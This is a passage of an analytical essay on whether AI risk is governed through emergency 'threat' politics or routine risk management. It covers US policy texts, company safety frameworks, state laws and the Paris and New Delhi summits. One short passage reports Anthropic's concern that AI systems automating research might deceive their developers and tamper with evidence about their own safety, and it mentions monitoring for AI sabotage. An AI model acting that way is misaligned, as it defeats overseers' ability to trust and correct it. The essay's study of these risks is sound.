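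Risk measures can also be hard to distinguish from threat politics. Morsut and Engen classify pandemic lockdowns as risk measures because the authorities explained them openly and the public thought them legitimate. But confining people to their homes is among the most extraordinary measures a government can take in peacetime. Classifying a policy by what the government does is safer than classifying it by how calmly the government explains it.

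### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells used the three-way scheme to study how influential Americans talk about AI. They picked 25 speech acts from federal bodies, scientific organisations and experts, and the press (only CNN and *The New York Times*), and tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation". They drew the first codes from the theory, added more after an initial reading, and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. They treated named adversaries and urgent calls to act as signs of threat logic. Signs of risk logic included attention to underlying causes and to conventional regulation.

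The code "security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times. "Regulation" appeared alongside "risk" 66 times but alongside "threat" only seven times. This roughly ninefold difference exceeds the threefold difference in how often "risk" and "threat" appeared overall, which suggests that talk of regulation is associated with talk of risk.

The clearest contrast is between two documents. In President Biden's executive order of October 2023, regulation accounted for 20.32 percent of all codings and militarization for 1.60 percent. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, regulation accounted for 3.34 percent and militarization for 10.67 percent. The commission also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to each institution's mandate. Most of the threat-based documents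 dated from Donald Trump's first term, but they left open whether the party in power might explain the difference, partly because Trump's 2020 order on the federal government's own use of AI resembled the risk-based texts. Two of the 25 documents, including a 2024 State Department statement, contained no security language of either kind and counted as ordinary politics.

Most of the scientists' texts took humanity as the referent object. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the statements from these meetings as risk-based. The participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity", but thought that research and a "prudent international governance regime" could reduce most of them. The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of May 2023 counted as threat-based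 because it named extinction, demanded that the risk be given priority and compared AI with nuclear war.

That last classification is debatable. The extinction statement might be better described as a warning that did not yet belong to either the politics of risk or the politics of threat. Both groups of scientists warned of the end of humanity and used the word "risk", but only the dialogues described how to govern the danger. The statement recommends no measure, so a reader could take it as support for a regulator or for a ban.

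A sample like this can show that both ways of speaking existed within one government and that documents from security bodies contained more talk of adversaries, but not how common either way of speaking was across the United States, let alone in China or the European Union. The researchers chose government documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, which guaranteed plenty of security language. Hand-coding also depends on judgement, and they report no test of whether a second person would have tagged the passages the same way. The gap between 2 and 11 percent is probably too large to be explained by differences in coding, but the decimal places mean little.

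The order and the commission's report are also hard to compare because they describe different dangers. The commission was concerned largely with China, whereas Biden's order dealt with AI that fails or that people misuse. Counting codes also doesn't measure legal force. Biden's order mostly discusses risk and regulation, but it relies on a Korean War emergency law for its authority to demand reports.

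### What companies and legislatures now require

The rules that have appeared since then mostly use the language of risk. After the 2024 Seoul summit, leading developers published safety frameworks built around capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company strengthened its precautions. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

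Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is an example of governing AI as a risk. One threshold covers systems that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these systems, Anthropic promises filters on dangerous requests, controls on who gets exemptions, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft. Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and that have so much access, that they could plausibly carry out sabotage. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months and sets no date for when the danger will be over.

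Legislators have meanwhile made some precautions compulsory:

| Law | Which developers | Main duties | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft | Report serious incidents without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice, depending on the harm |
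| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Those training models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; protect whistleblowers | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Register with the state and publish a safety framework | Report critical incidents within 72 hours |
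| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Submit to independent audits | Every year from 2028 |

A first violation of New York's RAISE Act carries a fine of up to $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

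California's law uses the computing threshold from Biden's order, but the state legislature passed it in the ordinary way. The governor who signed it had vetoed the tougher SB 1047 a year earlier. The law defines catastrophe on a much smaller scale than extinction, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its policy for harms as severe as existential threats, and addresses California's definition in a separate document.

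Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that reporting duties of this kind fit within normal politics, since drug companies and aircraft makers already have them. In their view, a system in which a government registered, monitored and controlled every AI model above a certain capability would probably require somebody to securitize AI first. The European Commission's powers fall between these cases, because it can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. A severe power like this is not extraordinary if the state routinely uses it on comparable products, and European officials have long been able to order dangerous toys and cars off the market.

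The American laws also contain compromises typical of ordinary politics. A company with revenue below $500 million is exempt from the heaviest duties, even if its model is as capable as a larger company's, because legislators did not want to burden small firms. The laws treat AI as a risk by requiring companies to take precautions before anyone has been hurt.

### A threshold met by expectation

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own thresholds, the one for AI systems that do AI research. The company worries that such systems could speed up progress so much that every other danger on its list would arrive sooner. Its policy treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities are improving at double the usual rate for reasons that plausibly include automation.

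Because progress compounds, doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain, as much as two ordinary years. The company has to compare the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest stretch it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. Anthropic (2026) reworded the definition in April after readers asked for more clarity, and the important words are that the company must "observe or expect" the doubling.

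In August, Anthropic reported that early signs pointed to a speed-up of less than double. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

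*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive drafts of the prospectus in which Anthropic, preparing to sell shares to the public, revised its account. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

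Counting expectations makes sense because benchmarks measure only models that already exist. By the time they show a doubling, the research behind it is finished, and a company that waited for the measurement would make its safety decisions too late. The company's approach is close to Corry's description of risk politics. It was responding to conditions that could make several kinds of harm more likely, though nobody had been harmed and there was no enemy.

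The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Zinner notes that the missing material included forecasts for future models, and that the prospectus did not specify the models, the amount of acceleration Anthropic expected, or its timing. Ordinary commercial confidentiality produced the kind of secrecy that governments claim in an emergency.

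Anthropic put the news in a document meant to help investors decide whether to buy shares, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone making a securitizing move would have taken the news to people who could grant emergency measures.

Meeting the threshold does not generally oblige the company to stop. It plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, and it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers models past the threshold. It promises to delay development as needed only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and only until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the November filing, it wrote that it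 was still "evaluating the implications".

### When the possible harm is extinction

Corry's distinction is easiest to apply to something like a flood, which has no intentions and leaves survivors who can rebuild. Nobody recovers from extinction, so it is hard to say when a safety margin is wide enough. Someone who assigns even a small probability to extinction could use the language of risk to justify closing every AI laboratory, or the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discussed.

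Opponents also reappear in the company frameworks as the stakes rise. For systems that automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against attackers backed by the most powerful states, and adopt controls that even a company's chief executive could not evade. It also warns that such systems might deceive their developers and tamper with the evidence about their own safety. This would set them apart from hazards such as floods, and could mean that the conditions a government has to manage are also the enemy it has to defeat.

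The limited evidence suggests that alarm turns into routine administration more often than the reverse. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), a study of climate politics, found that apocalyptic images rarely led to exceptional measures and mostly advanced risk management. It also argues that everyday risk management depends on such alarm for its legitimacy. AI has followed a similar course so far. Scientists warned of extinction from AI in May 2023, and by the end of 2026 three American states had passed laws on frameworks, incident reports and audits.

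The kind of politics that follows therefore depends less on the size of the harm than on whether the speaker thinks people can still govern the danger. The scientists at the international dialogues feared for humanity's existence but believed that research and international rules could remove most of the danger, so they asked for both. Someone who concludes that no test or safeguard could make superintelligence safe to build can only ask that nobody build it. That person is describing a threat, even if they call it a "risk". They may also be right, in which case riskification would be the wrong approach.

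### Whether thresholds weaken

Other critics fear that risk management will make the danger look normal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who favour risk management, concede that it can spread a vague, permanent sense of insecurity, until people accept it as part of life and start policing themselves.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, focus more on who sets the thresholds. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the American atomic bomb and later pioneered nuclear risk analysis. Starr held that technical experts in a democracy should measure a risk and let society's representatives decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, in line with everyday risks that people already tolerate. No government has agreed on a comparable figure for AI. Khlaaf and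 West argue that companies and AI safety organisations have instead set looser standards of their own, citing a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential dangers as justification.

Their main subject is military AI, and it would be unfair to treat every company framework as a cover for recklessness. But the point about who decides applies to Anthropic's policy, which calls for a "strong argument" that risks are under control instead of setting a number. The chief executive and one other officer normally judge whether the argument is strong enough.

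There is also some evidence that risk governance is weakening. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It then turned its more demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry, saying "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company still promises some things regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim, in the February 2026 report, that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

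*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite from inside Anthropic, acknowledges a move away from "hard commitments", but points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise them if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic itself argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. That is reasonable, but it also confirms the critics' suspicion that a company will relax its own thresholds under competition. Anthropic more or less accepts this, since it would prefer outside bodies to decide which safety arguments are good enough for all frontier developers.

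A broader argument for riskification is that it suits lasting dangers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that rival states can agree more easily on managing a risk than on fighting a threat, because they can take a risk seriously without a permanent emergency. Both writers hope that AI will eventually become a matter of ordinary politics. Commercial aviation's safety record shows that routine regulation doesn't have to be complacent. However, aviation regulators learn from accidents and near misses, and no one would survive human extinction to learn from it. Ordinary laws may also last longer than emergency ones. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, whereas repealing SB 53 would take a vote of California's legislature.

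California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework. The developer may still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Auditors can check whether a company has respected its threshold, but they learn little from this about whether the threshold was set at the right level. SB 53 and the European code of practice both leave companies to propose how much risk is too much.

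## How the summits moved from danger to opportunity

Many of the companies that made commitments at Seoul had published their safety frameworks by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, none of them presented its framework there. They talked about innovation and new products instead. Heads of government stopped discussing catastrophic risk while more companies were adopting precautions against it, and such precautions would soon appear in state laws.

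### Four ways out of an emergency

Governments may stop treating an issue as an emergency because they have solved it, because something else frightens them more, or because nobody mentions it any longer. Wæver's preference for desecuritization makes good sense in the first case but very little in the last. Lene Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) distinguishes these possibilities by sorting earlier studies into four forms. The last column of the table shows how the alarm might end if B's parliament had accepted that A is gassing the border provinces.

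| Form | What happens | A case from the literature | The smoke from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilization | Rivals accept each other as legitimate and discuss the issue in calmer terms, while the larger conflict continues | Détente during the Cold War | A and B set up a joint air-quality commission but still dispute the border |
| Replacement | One issue leaves the security agenda as another joins it | Turkey stopped treating Syria and Iran as threats while northern Iraq became one | B forgets the smoke because A is building a dam upstream |
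| Rearticulation | People find a political solution to the danger, and the issue becomes an ordinary political question | A referendum in 1920 and later minority policies settled the Danish–German border | A fits filters and compensates the sick |
| Silencing | The issue drops out of debate, though some people may still be in danger | After Sierra Leone's war, aid programmes funded male ex-soldiers and treated female ones as mere victims | B's health ministry stops publishing the deaths |

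One case can combine several forms of desecuritization. Some theorists think it always ends in replacement, with a new threat taking the place of the old one. Andreas Behnke drew this view from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who held that a political community cannot exist without an enemy. The Danish–German border is evidence against Behnke's view, since neither minority there sought a new threat after the two countries settled their dispute.

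Rearticulation is the hardest form of desecuritization to achieve because it requires a real solution. Hansen advises checking whether the original grievance is gone, since an apparent solution may be closer to silencing. She also points out that nobody can desecuritize an issue by declaring it no longer a threat, because the declaration keeps people talking about threats.

AI fits the scheme imperfectly because, strictly, people can desecuritize only what they have already securitized, and AI was no more than halfway to being securitized by the end of 2023. The leaders who met in Paris had almost no emergency measures to repeal. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order three weeks earlier, and the leaders could either continue or drop the unfinished attempt at securitization.

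### The Paris summit

Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and by "action" it mostly meant getting people and firms to adopt AI. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part in Paris, where the main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access to AI in poorer countries.

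The audience had also changed, because President Emmanuel Macron needed investors, whereas Sunak had needed other governments to accept a warning. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) greeted entrepreneurs and investors alongside the ministers and heads of state. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion over the next few years. Macron said the country's nuclear power stations could supply the electricity, so it had no need to "drill, baby, drill" as Trump proposed and could just "plug, baby, plug".

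Ursula von der Leyen, who had quoted the extinction statement in 2023, told delegates that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and presented €200 billion in investment. More than 60 European companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and the European Commission's new InvestAI initiative would add the other €50 billion.

Discussion of safety moved to the side events. Around 100 of these took place over about ten days, and some dealt with the loss of human control over AI. Yoshua Bengio seemed to be at all of them. He had coordinated the first *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on more than a hundred contributors and appeared a week before the summit. It was the nearest thing yet to the expert panel that Sunak and von der Leyen had called for in 2023, but the leaders did not mention it in their declaration, referring instead to a scientific panel that the United Nations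 had yet to set up.

One paragraph of the declaration concerns trust and safety, so CSIS slightly overstated the change when it concluded that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. In that paragraph, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted companies' voluntary commitments. But the only risks they promised to keep addressing were risks to "information integrity", such as disinformation.

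On other subjects, Paris looked much like the ordinary politics that Wæver wanted. For the first time at one of these summits, the leaders discussed AI's energy use. According to Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations*, the International Energy Agency announced an observatory that would collect data on AI's electricity needs. The declaration also provided for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. These were sensible measures, but neither electricity nor employment had ever been an emergency. The leaders offered no solution to the loss of control, which had come closer to being one, so the summit did not rearticulate that danger.

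### What Vance wanted to protect

JD Vance, the new American vice president, made the bluntest break with Bletchley in his *Remarks* (2025), a speech of about fifteen minutes on the summit's second day. According to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025), he began by saying he was there to talk not about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about "AI opportunity". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and attacked two European laws, one on online platforms and one on data protection, for the burdens they placed on companies. He left before von der Leyen spoke.

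On its own, Vance's opening would be an explicit attempt at silencing, but the rest of the speech was closer to replacement. He also told the delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", which implies that someone could lose it. He then described the rivals, saying that "hostile foreign adversaries" had "weaponized" AI to rewrite history, watch their own users and censor speech, and that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armies and intelligence services. He promised that the administration would block such efforts "full stop" and safeguard American AI.

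This passage has most of the parts of a securitizing move: an enemy, a referent object (the United States and its technology), and a claim to the right to block what the enemy is doing. But it was a short part of a speech mostly about growth, and Vance did not specify any emergency measure. The Trump administration developed the idea much further elsewhere, in its doctrine of a race with China.

### Sixty signatures and two refusals

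Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), the official text issued by Macron's press service on 11 February, lists 60 signatories, made up of 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published an identical list. Reports of the summit gave totals of 60, 61, 63 or 64, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* used two of these figures. Some of the higher totals may include governments that joined afterwards.

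Six of the 28 countries that had been at Bletchley are missing from the list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Britain and the United States. Only the British and American absences made headlines. A British spokesperson said that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, and Reuters quoted another spokesperson as saying Britain would join only initiatives that served its national interest.

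The United States gave no immediate reason for not signing, but CSIS reported that it disliked the emphasis on multilateral governance and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. So the United States apparently wanted the declaration to say less about governing AI together, whereas the other government apparently wanted more about security. Neither is on record as objecting that the declaration left out the danger to humanity, a complaint that came from outside government. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the March 2023 letter, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

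### New names for two institutes

On 14 February, three days after the summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and with the Home Office in a new team on criminal misuse. It would not study bias or freedom of speech. The press release also presented AI as an opportunity, announcing an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services.

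How much changed apart from the name is debatable. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards using frontier AI in its own defence and security services. This reading was largely a prediction, since the government had announced only that the institute would assess risks with the laboratory. The statement also warned that such systems were themselves vulnerable to cyberattack.

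After the change of name, Kyle (2025) still acknowledged the danger that the scientists had described. In a written statement to Parliament, he cited Bengio's report and accepted that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that Britain did not yet know the full extent of these risks but must not ignore them. However, he now wanted to protect the economy, the infrastructure that "keeps our nation secure" and "our democratic way of life", rather than humanity as a whole. He also called on the democratic world to maintain its leadership in AI.

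In June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would drop "safety" from its name and become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. FedScoop observed that its main job, testing models and dealing with industry, appeared largely unchanged.

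Lutnick justified the change by complaining that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. In 1995, Wæver had made a similar complaint about governments. But Lutnick also wanted the centre to keep commercial AI systems secure by American national security standards, so he was not proposing less security. The word "demonstrable" matters more than the new name because officials can demonstrate that a model helps someone write malicious software, but nobody can demonstrate in advance that a future model will escape human control.

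The European Union kept its vocabulary but moved to delay some of its rules. Its AI Act was due to apply in full from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the law and postponing its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, in many cases until December 2027. Companies had complained that the technical standards were not ready. The proposal was ordinary bargaining over cost and timing, and it left in place the existing duties on the most powerful general-purpose models. But under it, the people whom critics of Bletchley had wanted to protect, such as job applicants rejected by a faulty system, would wait longer for protection. The British institute had already excluded bias from its work. These governments did not turn their attention to AI's everyday harms as talk of extinction faded.

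### Three declarations compared

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, over five days in New Delhi in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the boost to investment at $200 billion. The organisers also won a Guinness World Record when 250,946 people pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly, according to New India Samachar's *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026).

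A count of words in the three official English texts shows that the debate concentrated on frontier risks at Bletchley but not at Paris. The count leaves out headings above the texts, lists of signatories and the word "cybersecurity". The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) was therefore wrong about Paris when it described India as widening a debate that had concentrated on these risks at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris.

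| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "risk", "risks" | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| "safe", "safety" | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| "frontier" | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| "catastrophic" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "secure", "security" | 1 (food security) | 2 | 4 |
| "innovation" | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| "opportunity", "opportunities" | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| "voluntary" | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| "humanity" | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The Bletchley text is somewhat longer than the other two, but the difference is much too small to explain why "risk" fell from 18 uses to one to none. More surprisingly, "opportunity" also became rarer. The Bletchley declaration had opened with AI's "enormous global opportunities", so the optimism was there before Paris. The later texts kept it but dropped most of Bletchley's discussion of risk.

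Small word counts in short documents are unreliable and depend on the language, so it helps to compare whole sentences too. The English version of the Paris declaration uses "safety" four times and never uses "security", but the French version has "sécurité" in all four places. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained important. The New Delhi sentence is nearly the same, but it refers to aspects instead of risks and no longer mentions urgency.

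The word "humanity" appears only in the New Delhi text, whose endorsers wanted humanity to share AI's benefits and enjoy a prosperous future. They did not describe it as being in danger. Their proposals included a charter on wider access to computing and other AI resources, a shared library of successful applications, and a collection of tools for making AI trustworthy. They called each of these voluntary.

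The number of endorsements kept growing after the summit. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. By 24 February the total had reached 91, including later endorsers such as Costa Rica and Guatemala, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Britain and the United States both endorsed the declaration. The United States had little reason to object to it as restrictive, since on security it recommends "industry-led voluntary measures". Britain's endorsement is harder to explain, because it had refused the Paris text partly for saying too little about national security, and the New Delhi text says barely more.

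### Whether AI left security politics

For most of the governments involved, AI risk left the realm of security politics, if it had ever been there. Countries such as Kenya and Indonesia signed a warning at Bletchley but took no emergency measures, and in Paris and New Delhi they negotiated over access, skills, energy and investment, all questions on which a government can compromise. Even for the United States and Britain, renaming an AI safety institute is not an extraordinary measure, and much of the British institute's new work on fraud and abuse images is police work.

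But the two governments with the most influential institutes continued to describe AI as a danger to the nation. Kyle made his announcement at a security conference. Lutnick's centre got instructions about adversaries, and Vance promised to block those adversaries. CSIS thought the summit showed that AI had become a source of geopolitical competition rather than a reason to cooperate. The evidence from Washington and London fits a change of referent object, from both humanity and the nation to the nation alone, better than a general exit from security politics.

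"Replacement" describes this only loosely, because the national framing was not new. The US National Security Commission on AI had warned about China two years before the 2023 extinction statement. Concern about humanity's survival joined the older concern about rivals that year, and faded first. Under Behnke's theory, the search for an enemy would explain why. A simpler explanation is that states already have ministries, budgets and allies for dealing with foreign adversaries, and nothing comparable for protecting the species.

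The New Delhi declaration could also be mistaken for stabilization, because the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed it. That is a limited achievement, since rivals can sign such a text without settling anything between them. Détente worked because the two sides negotiated over the contacts that had alarmed them. The New Delhi declaration contains nothing about military AI, chips or the control of advanced models, and the Paris declaration had expressly covered only civilian uses.

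### Correction or silence

Supporters of the new approach can appeal to democratic choice. Hansen notes that a government that declares an emergency can withhold information, so the public may never learn enough to object. Without an emergency, more people can take part in politics and change their minds. Britain and the United States had also both elected new governments since Bletchley, and Trump had campaigned on revoking Biden's order. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised Vance for rejecting precautionary regulation and letting entrepreneurs build without asking permission.

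Participation also widened, from 29 signatories to the Bletchley declaration to 91 for New Delhi's. Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria were among the nine founders of the Paris summit's platform for public-interest AI. A government whose citizens lack reliable electricity may reasonably put access to AI ahead of the behaviour of models that nobody has built yet. Defenders of the shift towards opportunity can add that the alarm of 2023 went beyond the evidence, as Bareis and colleagues argue, and that no catastrophe had followed.

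The argument from participation is flawed because the larger group of governments agreed to much less. Some European officials were so unimpressed by the results of Paris that they told CSIS they might ask for the summits to end. The absence of a catastrophe by February 2025 is also weak evidence about the risks of models that companies had yet to train. Frontier AI had become far more capable since Bletchley, so critics thought the leaders had chosen a bad time to stop discussing the risks.

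The silence about AI's dangers was confined mostly to meetings of heads of government. Bengio's report reached ministers, Kyle quoted it to Parliament, both institutes kept testing models, and American states passed laws on catastrophic risk, so critics go too far if they claim that the summits ended discussion of the danger everywhere. The silence among heads of government still matters because a state legislature cannot negotiate limits with China, and only national leaders can agree on what to do if a model proves uncontrollable.

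The defence based on democratic choice also fails on the loss of control. In Hansen's account, politicising an issue means claiming that it matters and opening it to dispute. The leaders did this for jobs and energy. They could have done the same for the loss of control by putting the Safety Report on the agenda and letting sceptical governments attack it, which would also have been the best way to correct any exaggeration. Instead, they published two declarations that omitted the subject. Voters had no position to accept or reject, and no government had solved the problem when emergency language returned later in 2026.

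## When the rival state becomes the threat

While some leaders stopped discussing AI's danger to humanity, concern about a different danger was growing in Washington. The people raising it mostly agreed with the scientists of 2023 that AI might soon upend the world, but disagreed with them about whom to protect and from what.

National securitization changes the shared warning's referent object from humanity to one nation, and its threat from the technology to the rival that might get it first. This reverses the remedy, because people who fear a rival want their own side to speed up instead of wanting everyone to slow down. Suppose country B has been complaining about smoke from country A's coal power station, but then decides that the real danger is A's lead in electricity. B stops asking for filters and builds a bigger station of its own. Citizens of both countries now breathe more smoke,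 and each government can use the other's station to justify its own.

### Sears and the ten warnings

Nathan Sears gave the fullest account of this displacement in his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023). He examined why states so rarely mobilize against dangers to humanity as a whole. He died in March 2023, soon after finishing the thesis and days before the open letter that called for a pause in AI training.

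Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as a case in which a credible speaker warns that humanity's existence is at stake and proposes an extraordinary solution, but governments respond too weakly to keep humanity safe. Because this definition depends on results, governments could accept the warning and take emergency measures, which is more than they did at Bletchley, and it would still count as a failure if the danger remained.

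Gideon Futerman, a researcher who writes online as Deogin, lists ten cases and counts four as at least partly successful: biological weapons, nuclear proliferation, the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the prospect that soot from burning cities would block out the sun). The other six are the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI.

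Sears thought that the great powers decide the outcome because, without a world government, the strongest states are both the main actors declaring threats and the main audience they must convince. He had earlier defined a great power as a state able to destroy humanity, which left the United States, Russia and China. These states can limit themselves and press others to follow if they agree that a common danger matters more than their disputes, but if each believes that its survival depends on beating the others, it will see any limit as a way to lose.

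Three conditions affect which belief wins: the stability of the balance of power, the influence of domestic interest groups on the government, and leaders' own views of the threat. Sears's three in-depth cases are atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. According to Deogin, one key reason the plan failed was that the Americans already had the bomb. The Soviet Union would not give up building its own until the Americans gave up theirs.

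### What the cases can prove

Sears's ten cases include fewer than ten independent examples. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so the same governments were often having the same argument. The cases of AI, biodiversity loss and the climate emergency were also unfinished when Sears wrote, so calling them failures was partly a forecast.

Some of the verdicts are debatable too. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to a fellow researcher, Belfield (2023) asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme ever. He also suggested the limits on missile defences, which are not on the list, as an excellent example of great-power consensus. Counting the convention as a failure and adding the missile treaty as a success would barely change the score, from four out of ten to four out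 of eleven. The convention's classification matters more for the three cases Sears studied in depth, because it is the only success among them.

"Great-power consensus" is also nearly the same as the outcome Sears wanted it to explain. Once Washington, Moscow and Beijing agree that a danger to humanity demands extraordinary measures, most of the macrosecuritization has already happened. His three background conditions are more useful because a researcher can look for them before knowing how a case turned out.

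Causation is harder to establish. Rivalry might produce both the talk of national survival and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing the talk would achieve little. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work, offers two other reasons why states kept the atomic bomb. Leaders disagreed at the start about whether it endangered humanity. Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered international control. Later, many people came to believe that nuclear weapons made major wars rarer, which gave them a reason to keep the weapons. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, put more weight on the division of the world into states, which they think inclines policymakers to "eternalize" global dangers.

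The successes Sears cites fit these explanations at least as well as his own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promised not to build any, so it served those five countries' interests as well as humanity's. Great powers may simply cooperate when they have to give up little.

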